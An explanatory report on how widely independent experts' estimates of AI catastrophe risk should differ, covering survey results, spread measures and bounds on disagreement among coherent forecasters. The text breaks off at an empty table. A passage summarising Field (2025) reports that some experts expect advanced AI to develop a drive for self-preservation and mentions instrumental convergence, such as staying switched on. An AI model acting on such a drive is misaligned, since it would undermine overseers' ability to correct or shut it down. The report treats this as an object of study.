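# How widely independent experts should disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe

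## What does it mean for experts to estimate a risk independently?

Some AI researchers estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent disaster, by a given date. People in the field often call this number p(doom), though "catastrophe estimate" is a plainer name. These estimates now appear in debates about how governments should regulate AI. No such disaster has ever happened, so nobody can calculate the probability from past cases, and published estimates range from near zero to near certainty.

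Observers draw opposite conclusions from how much the estimates differ. Some think AI safety researchers, who work on preventing such a disaster, agree too readily. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared academics' old wariness of the field to the suspicion people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Others infer from the disagreement that nobody knows much. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, opens with the "astonishingly little agreement" in the debate and attributes the uncertainty far more to ignorance than to randomness. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make both complaints in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They call forecasters' numbers "all over the place" and describe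 the safety community as an echo chamber where a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause.

These complaints can both be true, since a small community may share a bias while the wider pool of forecasters guesses. But assessing either complaint requires a baseline for how much spread to expect among people who thought the matter through for themselves. Without one, a critic can dismiss a narrow spread as groupthink and a wide one as guesswork. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes how one prominent thinker's guess might become a consensus and adds that the range in surveys could have been even wider, but gives no baseline for how wide it should be. It is also unclear how much experts agree in the first place. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, suggests that the field is more split on important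 questions than an outsider may infer.

### Separate evidence, separate reasoning, unadjusted answers

People use "independent" in at least three senses, which the theory of juries helps distinguish. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem assumes that jurors all have the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that their errors are unrelated. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority of a 101-person jury is right about 98% of the time.

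Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain that Condorcet's theorem requires every additional juror to bring an additional item of evidence, as though each had viewed the crime scene from a different spot. This is independence as *separate evidence*. In a real courtroom, jurors all watch the same witnesses but interpret them separately, which is *separate reasoning on shared evidence*. Dietrich and List prove that the majority's reliability then cannot exceed the probability that the evidence points to the truth. If the wind blows an innocent man's hair onto the crime scene, a thousand careful jurors may convict him. In another of their examples, an outsider who knows that the defendant is guilty watches ten jurors vote to acquit. The outsider will conclude that the shared evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to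 acquit as well. Under Condorcet's assumption, the ten votes would not change what the outsider expects from the eleventh.

In the remaining sense, *unadjusted answers*, an estimate is independent if the expert hasn't moved it towards other people's answers out of deference. EA Forum's *Independent impression*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines an independent impression as a belief that someone forms without deferring to the beliefs of others. An all-things-considered belief allows for such deference. A researcher who adopts a colleague's argument can still have an independent impression, but one who moves towards the colleague's number merely because the colleague holds it no longer has one.

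Two experts who read the same articles and never compare numbers have no separate evidence, though neither has adjusted their answer to the other's. Lohn calls such a pair "not independent", which is right for his purpose because he wants to combine their assessments, and counting the same articles twice would overstate what the pair knows. But this doesn't mean that either expert deferred to the other. A student who learned the whole case for AI risk from one teacher, and then writes down a probability without looking at anybody else's, also hasn't adjusted their answer, but they have done little separate reasoning.

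From here on, *independent reasoning* means reaching an estimate without adjusting it to other people's estimates, even if everyone uses the same evidence. Critics who speak of groupthink are concerned with this kind of independence, and it is the only kind that researchers who read the same public literature can fully achieve.

Experts who estimate a risk independently can still give similar answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, separate causal dependence, where one person's opinion affects another's, from probabilistic dependence, where opinions merely correlate. A common cause can make opinions correlate without any contact between people, as when sunny weather puts every juror in a forgiving mood. Dietrich, in *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, before the financial crisis. They shared theoretical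 assumptions and looked at the same apparently safe bank balance sheets, so their opinions would have been dependent even if they had worked in isolation. Some correlation is also desirable, because if two jurors are competent, both track the truth, and a "guilty" from one raises the chance of a "guilty" from the other. So similar estimates of catastrophe risk do not prove that anyone copied. To detect herding, which means moving towards other people's answers for reasons other than the information in them, an observer has to know how similar the answers would have been without it.

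### One person's uncertainty and a group's disagreement

Suppose ten people all put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 50%. They agree with each other, though each is as unsure as anyone can be about a yes-or-no event. In a second group of ten, five people say 1% and five say 99%. Everyone in this group is nearly sure, but the two halves disagree almost completely. Both groups average 50%, so a report that gave only the average would not show the difference between them.

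The two quantities add up in a simple way. For a yes-or-no event, p(1−p) measures the uncertainty in a probability p. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to zero at either end. Write p̄ for the group's average. Then

p̄(1−p̄) = average of p(1−p) + average of (p−p̄)²

The left side is the uncertainty in the pooled estimate. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individuals, and the second is their disagreement. For the unanimous group, 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, and for the divided group, 0.25 = 0.0099 + 0.2401. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement* (2024) proves that the same split holds for a wide class of scoring rules and for both discrete and continuous forecasts.

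Economists distinguish disagreement among forecasters from the uncertainty each forecaster has. Direct measures of uncertainty are scarce, so researchers often use the dispersion of forecasts instead, as Liberty Street Economics' *What Does Disagreement Tell Us about Uncertainty?* (2015) explains. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1987) tested this substitution using a survey that asked forecasters for both a single best guess and probabilities over a range of outcomes. The best guesses tended to be closer together than the forecasters' own uncertainty warranted. Disagreement and uncertainty were generally positively related, so disagreement is a rough sign of uncertainty but doesn't reliably show how large it is.

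Unlike a forecast that growth will be 2%, a probability of catastrophe already expresses the forecaster's doubt about the outcome. But it doesn't show how much knowledge the estimate rests on. Lohn proposes asking experts to divide their confidence into evidence for the catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. An expert who divides it 0.25, 0.75 and 0 would state a probability of 25%. So would an expert who divides it 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, because Lohn's conversion depends only on the balance between the two kinds of evidence. A survey that records only a probability from each person cannot distinguish these experts. It can show that two people disagree, but not that one of them would abandon her figure after a single good argument.

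### Measuring the spread

The rest of this report mainly uses three measures of spread. The *standard deviation in percentage points* is the square root of the average squared distance from the group's mean. The *interquartile range* is the interval that holds the middle half of the answers. The *standard deviation in log-odds* uses the same formula as the first measure, but first converts each probability p to the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). On that scale, 50% is 0, 10% is −2.2, 1% is −4.6 and 0.1% is −6.9, so 0.1% is about as far from 1% as 1% is from 10%.

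The choice of scale can reverse a comparison. Suppose three people answer 1%, 2% and 4%, and three others answer 30%, 45% and 60%.

| Answers | Standard deviation, percentage points | Width of interquartile range, percentage points | Standard deviation, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 4% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 30%, 45%, 60% | 12.2 | 15 | 0.51 |
| ten people at 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| five at 1%, five at 99% | 49 | 98 | 4.6 |

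(With only three answers, the quartiles require interpolation.) The trio with the high answers disagrees ten times as much as the trio with the low ones in percentage points, but slightly less in log-odds. Expected losses grow in proportion to the probability, so percentage points measure how far two people should differ over what to spend on prevention. Log-odds measure how much evidence separates them, because under Bayes' rule two people who agree on how strongly a finding counts will shift by the same amount in log-odds, wherever they start.

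On the log-odds scale, 1% is as far from one in a million as it is from 99%, a distance of 9.2 in both cases. A reader may well feel that two people who both think a catastrophe very unlikely are closer than that. An answer of exactly 0% is a worse problem, because its log-odds are minus infinity and the analyst has to drop the answer or invent a replacement. The interquartile range avoids this problem as long as fewer than a quarter of the group answer zero, but it leaves out the answers outside the middle half. Because catastrophe estimates include both tiny and very large probabilities, no single measure is adequate for them.

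### What a risk without precedent lacks

To estimate the chance that a driver will crash, a motor insurer starts from a base rate, the frequency of crashes among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of comparison group might move such an estimate by 20% or so, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparison groups, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is informative. They concede that the problem is one of degree. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who argues that even a Greek exit from the euro had precedents if it was treated as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. But these comparison groups, though all defensible, can give different base rates, so forecasters who choose different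 groups can disagree before they have looked at anything specific to Greece.

An event that no one has seen can still have a base rate. No human has seen an asteroid impact large enough to threaten the species, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate how often large ones occur from how frequency falls with size. There is no comparable series of small AI catastrophes that differ from the large one only in scale.

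People also can't learn from repeated outcomes when an event is a one-off. If a school of election forecasters tended to overestimate incumbents' chances, a few elections would reveal the bias. No similar record would show whether catastrophe estimates tended to be too high or too low.

Finally, nobody can score the estimates later. Extinction would leave no one to score them, and survival to 2100 would be compatible with a risk of 1% or 30%. A forecaster's record on other questions helps less than one might expect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is equally good except that he never gives a probability below 1%. It would take at least a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster comes out ahead under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors. These numbers are inflated because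 the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, it would take roughly a hundred thousand forecasts under the logarithmic score, which is still more than anyone is likely to make in a lifetime.

Estimates of a risk usually converge through base rates, repeated outcomes and scoring. Where all three are missing, people may keep their prior, the probability they held before weighing the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI forecasters do this. A wide spread of estimates is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, because careful people with different priors would have little to bring their estimates together. Agreement is also weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, since nothing would correct a shared error.

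### Comparing one field with another

We can judge whether a spread of estimates is large by comparing it with spreads in other fields, provided that all the estimates are probabilities that a stated event will happen by a stated date.

People who agree completely about the risk will give different figures if they are asked about different dates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% a year from 2026 onwards should answer 2.4% for a catastrophe by 2050 and 7.1% for one by 2100. Two such people who each answered a different one of these questions would seem to disagree by a factor of three. Likewise, someone who counts only human extinction as a catastrophe will give a lower figure than someone with the same views who also counts a permanent loss of human control.

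Forecasts of a quantity, such as economic growth or degrees of warming, must be converted into probabilities before their spread can be compared with the spread of catastrophe estimates, because the two have no common unit. Suppose one economist expects growth of 1% next year and another expects 3%, and each thinks a typical error is 1.5 percentage points. If errors follow a bell curve, the first economist's forecast implies a 25% chance that the economy shrinks, and the second's implies 2%. If both instead regard 3 points as a typical error, the same growth forecasts imply 37% and 16%. The gap in log-odds falls from 2.7 to 1.1, although neither economist has changed her best guess. The conversion therefore requires each forecaster's own uncertainty, which many surveys don't collect.

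The form of the question is also worth checking. titotal describes a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute in which college graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute showed respondents from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. The new wording and examples changed the typical answer by nearly six orders of magnitude for the same event and date, so a difference between two surveys that asked in different ways may have little to do with what the respondents believe.

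## How widely do estimates of AI catastrophe differ?

The Centre for Effective Altruism holds a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, called the Summit on Existential Security. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25% and the mean 34.1%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points and an interquartile range of 14% to 50%.

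This is a wide spread for a community that critics call an echo chamber. Under the formula from the previous section, the uncertainty in the group's average is 0.341 × 0.659, or about 0.225. Disagreement between attendees accounts for 0.059 of that, or roughly a quarter, and each attendee's own doubt accounts for the rest.

The question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war, engineered pandemics and anything else that could end human control of the future. One attendee wrote that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Each answer is therefore an upper limit on that attendee's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe.

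The organisers also asked when AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy. People who expected this sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was −0.25, so differences in expected timing account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Most of the disagreement must have other sources, such as how hard people think it is to control advanced AI.

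### Earlier surveys of people who work on AI risk

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports the results of a survey sent to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, of whom 75 replied. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time was 10%, and the mean was 23%. The definition of existential catastrophe covered both extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

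Nine months later, a survey of a similar population produced a median three times as high. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports estimates from 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Their median estimate was 30%, and their mean about 40%, that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended. For the same outcome caused by too little technical safety research, the median was 20% and the mean about 30%. Among the respondents who left comments, estimates for the first of these causes ranged from 2% to 96%.

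Part of the gap between the two surveys comes from who replied. Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism. Its staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in his survey, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier one, and their median was 70%. But if we drop them and everyone who named no employer, the survey's median only falls to 26%. The answer format probably mattered too. Bensinger let people write any number, while Clarke and his colleagues offered a menu with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal.

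Bensinger had also predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a permanent, drastic loss of value from unsolved technical safety problems above 10%. In his survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) gave an answer above 10% to a similar question. The sample is small, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that even an insider can overestimate how much his colleagues agree.

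### AI researchers in general

People who work on AI risk are a small part of the AI field, and people who think the risk is negligible have little reason to join them. The research project AI Impacts has run four surveys of a broader group, researchers who published at leading AI conferences and in journals. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

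In the first two rounds, researchers were asked to assume that advanced AI had been built and estimate how likely its long-run effect was to be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a median of 5% both times, although Zhang and colleagues found 2% with a similar question. The probabilities of all the outcomes had to add up to 100%. Someone who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-million chance would therefore have to enter 0.0001% and make the other numbers fit, and would find it much easier to round to 0% or 1%.

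Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also asked how likely AI progress is to cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 researchers who received this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites as a benchmark. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large probabilities.

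AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median on the same question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. Across 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

Opinion shifted less than the doubling of the median suggests. Many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few respondents change their minds. Only 51% gave 10% or more, so a slightly different sample could have had a lower median. The mean rose by just two percentage points. The researchers' typical estimate of when machines will outperform humans at every task moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2042 in the 2024 one, so views on timing changed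 far more than views on the danger.

Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied to the 2024 survey, and Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because they publish less than they used to. The answers may also be out of date. In December 2024, 34% of respondents preferred slower AI progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion could well have shifted between the two surveys, though their samples and wording may also differ.

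Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect AI Impacts of framing its questions to suit funders from the effective altruism movement. Grace replies that at least one survey should check whether researchers worry about existential risk. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. This is consistent with a median of 10%, since someone can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about disinformation.

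In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about their beliefs and their knowledge of safety research, and found that their views fell into two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and expected to be able to switch off a misbehaving system, while those in the other expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation. Asked how strongly they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff.

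The least concerned experts also knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field infers that better explanations of such concepts would help, but the correlation could equally exist because worried people read more about safety. His sample included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme, and answers on an agreement scale do not give probabilities. Still, the clusters suggest that a researcher's estimate is part of a broader view of what AI is, so a new fact about one system may not change the estimate much.

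### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It gave experts and superforecasters background material, including earlier expert estimates where these existed, and asked them to explain their answers. Participants then debated in teams and could earn money by persuading others, but their answers hardly converged. These answers are best read as a 2022 baseline, since the same people might answer differently now.

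| Human extinction caused by AI by | 29 AI experts, median | 88 superforecasters, median | Gap, percentage points | Gap, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.02 | 5.3 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The two groups differ more in percentage points for later dates, but less in log-odds. The AI experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and 8 times for 2100.

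Differences within each group are larger still. A 2026 reanalysis found that the highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. On a logarithmic scale, most AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, with two far lower. The 15 general existential-risk experts agreed most closely, and their answers for 2100 varied by one or two orders of magnitude.

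For 2030, the general existential-risk experts were also deeply divided, and the AI experts' answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The reanalysis gives no definite explanation for why the short-term answers differed more, but disagreement about timing could produce this pattern. Suppose two people think that advanced AI would have a 10% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrived. One gives it a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 95% chance by 2100, while the other gives it 0.01% and 60%. Their estimates of extinction by 2030 are then 2% and 0.001%, a factor of 2,000 apart, but their estimates for 2100 are 9.5% and 6%.

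The spread on a logarithmic scale also depends on how the analyst treats zeros. Seven of the experts and superforecasters gave exactly 0% for 2100. The reanalysis plotted zeros as one in a quadrillion, left them out of the standard deviations and kept them in the medians and interquartile ranges. Leaving them out makes the standard deviation too small, but if we include them, the result depends heavily on the number that replaces them. For example, if 95 of 100 people have a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds around an average of −6, or about 0.25%, and the other five answer zero, replacing the zeros with one in a billion raises the standard deviation to 4.3. Using one in a quadrillion raises it to 6.9.

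The surveys that asked for probabilities compare as follows.

| Survey and date of answers | Sample | Event | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 and 2022 | 352 and 738 AI researchers | extremely bad long-run outcome, if advanced AI is built | 5% in both | not comparable |
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | 75 safety and governance researchers | existential catastrophe due to AI, any time | 10% | mean 23% |
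| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | future drastically less valuable because AI does not do what its deployers intended, any time | 30% | mean about 40%; commenters' answers from 2% to 96% |
| XPT, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | highest answer 100 billion times the lowest above zero |
| XPT, 2022 | 29 AI experts | extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | mostly from 0.1% to near certainty |
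| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, any time | 5% | mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers, 1,489 answers across three wordings | extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 10% | mean 18.2%; 26% of answers at 25% or more |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, any cause | 25% | interquartile range 14–50%; standard deviation 24.2 points |

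### How much of the spread comes from wording?

No two of the organisations in the table asked about quite the same event. The 2023 AI Impacts survey provides the cleanest test of how wording affects the answers, because Grace and colleagues put four versions of the question to researchers from the same pool at the same time. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that one version produced a median of 10% and the others 5%. That is a difference of 0.75 in log-odds, so the wording had some effect, but a small one compared with the differences between people.

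The definition of the outcome can matter more. Two Summit attendees read the same wording but estimated different things. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, while the other would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it. In Bensinger's survey, a respondent who answered 50% added that their answer would be more like 15% on a narrower reading. That difference of 1.7 in log-odds is nearly as large as the distance between the lower and upper quartiles at the Summit.

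Estimates of catastrophe can be high even for the near future if the term includes harms short of human extinction. The 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about harms such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave such harm at least a 10% chance within five years for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used a threshold between this and extinction, asking experts and forecasters about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article (2026). Using "catastrophe" for all of these outcomes without defining it would make people who agree appear to disagree.

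The period a question covers has a similar effect. When Clarke and colleagues limited their question to the next 50 years, the median fell from 10% to 5% and the mean from 23% to 12%. In the XPT, moving the date from 2030 to 2100 raised the AI experts' median 150-fold. Yet people often give public estimates without a date. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50% without saying by when, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out.

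The same paper cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. This is a conditional probability. If he thought regulation or a slowdown had an even chance of happening and would remove the risk entirely, his unconditional estimate would be 35%. If he thought it would only cut the risk to 40%, his unconditional estimate would be 55%. Nobody can compare his figure with Irving's without knowing how likely he thinks regulation or a slowdown is and how much he thinks it would reduce the risk.

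A question can also contain a less visible condition. The organisers of a public event at Harvard added the word "unimpeded" in brackets to the AI Impacts question, and their audience gave a mean of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the added word as one possible reason for the difference, along with a self-selected audience, a choice of ranges instead of free answers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. It isn't possible to say how much each contributed.

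The largest known effect of question format comes from asking for odds instead of percentages. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of the public, asking for odds and giving examples of rare events lowered the median estimate for human extinction by a factor of about a million, or roughly 14 in log-odds. Professional forecasters may be less affected, but the result casts doubt on comparisons of very small probabilities from surveys that used different methods.

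Wording therefore explains much of the difference between surveys' medians, but less of the disagreement within a single survey. The 88 superforecasters all answered the same question in the same format, with the same date and background material, and their estimates still differed by a factor of billions.

### Percentage points against log-odds

Among the groups with published quartiles, Summit attendees have the widest spread in percentage points, with 36 points between the lower and upper quartiles. Respondents to Bensinger's survey may have been about as far apart. In log-odds, however, the Summit's quartiles are only 1.8 apart, and even its most extreme answers, 5% and 95%, are only 5.9 apart.

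Superforecasters show the reverse. Half of them put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.38% or less, whereas the lower half of the Summit attendees ranges from 5% to 25%. But superforecasters are the most widely spread group in log-odds, where their highest and lowest nonzero answers are at least 25 apart. The highest and lowest answers from the XPT's AI experts are also far apart on both scales, but their median is 3%, so half of them are within 3 points of each other.

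Much of the contrast in percentage points arises because probabilities can't go below zero. A group whose typical answer is 25% has more room to disagree in points than one whose typical answer is 0.38%. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, the median was 10% and about a quarter of answers were 25% or higher. Among Summit attendees, the median was 25% and the upper quartile was 50%. The gap between the median and the upper quartile is 15 points for the researchers and 25 for the attendees, but in log-odds it is 1.1 for both groups.

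A person at the Summit's lower quartile would need evidence about six times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't to reach the upper quartile. When we pool the XPT's experts and superforecasters and leave out answers of zero, the middle 90% of estimates of extinction risk from AI for 2100 run from about one in a million to 37%. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top would take evidence about 600,000 times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't.

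## How far can people disagree if they differ only in what they know?

The most charitable explanation for such large differences is that people have seen different evidence. An employee of an AI company may have read unpublished test results, while a historian may know of earlier warnings about technology that did not come true. If both started from the same view of the world and reasoned without error, how far apart could their estimates be?

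Probability theorists have a precise version of this question. Let A be the event that a catastrophe happens by some date. Everyone starts with the same prior for A, written μ, and agrees on how likely each piece of evidence would be with and without a catastrophe. Each person then sees some of the evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. That person's estimate is

X = P(A | what this person knows)

Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions*, follow the statisticians Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera in calling probability estimates coherent when the people who hold them share a prior and differ only in the information they have. If two of these people had the same information, they would give the same probability. Their information can overlap a lot, a little or not at all.

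### Why each person's estimates average to the prior

Suppose the prior is 10%, and an expert runs a test that raises an alarm 80% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance of an alarm is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%. After an alarm the expert should put the risk at 0.08/0.26, or about 31%, and after no alarm at 0.02/0.74, or about 2.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by how often the expert would reach each one, is 10%, the same as the prior.

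This holds for any test. Multiplying each possible estimate by the chance of seeing the evidence that leads to it gives the chance that the expert sees that evidence and a catastrophe occurs. Adding these products over all the evidence she might see gives the total chance of a catastrophe, which is the prior. So an expert who expects the evidence to raise her estimate on average should have raised it already.

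The average is over everything one person might have learned, not over the people in a survey. If a hundred experts watch the same test and the alarm goes off, all hundred will say 31%.

Coherent estimates are also calibrated, meaning that a catastrophe follows in 31% of the situations in which the expert says 31%. Most of the limits on disagreement come from this property.

### How often can two people be far apart?

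Two coherent people can't always give opposite answers of 0% and 100%, because one of them would be certain and wrong each time, and a calibrated person is never wrong when certain. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to show that some patterns of disagreement are impossible even when each person's answers average to the prior.

Smaller gaps are possible, but a very large one must be rare, as a short proof by the mathematician Jim Pitman shows. If two people are at least 90 percentage points apart, one must say 10% or less and the other 90% or more, so one of them is confident and wrong whatever happens. A calibrated person who gives such a confident answer is wrong at most 10% of the time, so the chance that a given person is confident and wrong is at most 10%. The chance that at least one of the two is confident and wrong, and therefore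 the chance of a gap this large, is at most 20%. In general, two coherent people differ by 1−δ or more with probability at most 2δ, as long as δ is below one half.

Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory Predictions*, lowered the limit to 2δ/(1+δ) and proved that it can't go any lower. For a gap of 90 points, δ is 0.1 and the limit is 18.2%. Two experts could reach this limit if, for example, a catastrophe can happen in two ways, each with a probability of 1 in 11, and never in both at once. One expert can tell for certain whether the first is under way, and the other can tell whether the second is. An expert who finds nothing says 10%, because the catastrophe could still happen the other way. There is a 2 in 11 (18.2%) chance that a catastrophe is coming, in which case one expert says 100% and the other 10%. Otherwise both say 10%.

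If two people differ only in what they know, the chance that their probabilities are at least 99 percentage points apart is at most 2%. The limit is 40% for a gap of at least 75 points and 57% for at least 60 points. There is no limit for 50 points, because if both people start at 50% and one learns the truth while the other learns nothing, they always end up exactly 50 points apart.

Burdzy and Pal's limit assumes that each person may know things the other doesn't. Burdzy and Pitman show that the limit on the chance of a 90-point gap falls to 10% if one person knows everything the other knows and more. This might apply to a company researcher who has read all the public literature and an outsider who has read only that.

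A low prior restricts disagreement further. Burdzy and Pitman also show that the average gap between two coherent people is at most 2μ(1−μ), which is 50 points for a prior of 50% but only 5.82 points for a prior of 3%. With a prior of 3%, then, a gap of at least 90 points can occur at most 5.82/90, or 6.5%, of the time.

### The highest and lowest answers in a survey

These limits apply to two people chosen before anyone answers. Someone who picks out the most extreme answers in a survey is choosing the pair afterwards, from many possible pairs.

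Cichomski and Osękowski (2022), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, worked out what this does to the limit. With n people, the chance that the highest and lowest answers differ by at least δ, where δ now stands for the gap itself and is above one half, is at most

n(1−δ)/(2−δ)

or 100% if the formula gives more than that. For a gap of 90 points it gives n/11. With two people this is the 18.2% from before, and with eleven people it reaches 100%.

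Eleven coherent people can always have answers 90 points apart. Suppose they share a prior of 50%. One of them, picked at random, learns the truth. Of the other ten, nine receive evidence that points the right way and one receives equally strong evidence that points the wrong way. None of the ten knows which kind they have. If a catastrophe is coming, one person says 100%, nine say 90% and one says 10%. If it isn't, one says 0%, nine say 10% and one says 90%. Everyone is calibrated, because people who say 90% are right nine times out of ten. The range is 90 points in both cases, but nine of the eleven agree exactly, so the interquartile range is zero.

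The answers at the Summit on Existential Security also ranged over 90 points, from 5% to 95%, but they came from 59 people. According to another formula that Cichomski and Osękowski report, the average distance between the highest and lowest answers from that many coherent people could be as large as 57/58, or 98 points. The range of answers in a large survey is therefore very weak evidence of whether its respondents share a prior, because it mostly reflects how many people answered.

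The number of confident people on each side is more informative. In the earlier group, where five people say 1% and five say 99%, half are 99% sure and wrong whatever happens. Among coherent people, the share who are 99% sure and wrong averages at most 1%, so it can reach one half at most 2% of the time. Two confident camps are therefore much harder to explain by differences in evidence than two stray answers at the extremes.

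### A ceiling on the spread within a group

The standard deviation uses everyone's answer, so it depends less on a few outliers. *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2022) proves that the expected variance of the answers in a group of coherent people is at most μ(1−μ)/4. A group with an even number of people reaches this maximum when half of them know the truth and half know nothing.

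To see why, let T be 1 if a catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. A person who knows the truth answers T and a person who knows nothing answers the prior, μ, so both are equally far from the point halfway between T and μ. For anyone who knows something in between, the distance varies, but its square still averages μ(1−μ)/4. The expert with the alarm, for instance, has an average squared distance of 0.0225, which is 0.1 × 0.9/4. The average squared distance from a group's answers to a point is smallest when that point is their mean, so their expected variance can't exceed μ(1−μ)/4. *Coherent distributions* (Kravchenko, 2024) describes the same fact geometrically, with every coherent opinion lying on a sphere whose diameter runs from the prior to the truth.

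The table shows the limits for several priors. The last column is the square root of the largest expected variance.

| Shared prior | Largest average gap between two people, points | Upper limit on the chance that two people are 90 points apart | Ceiling on the spread in a group, points |
|---|---|---|---|
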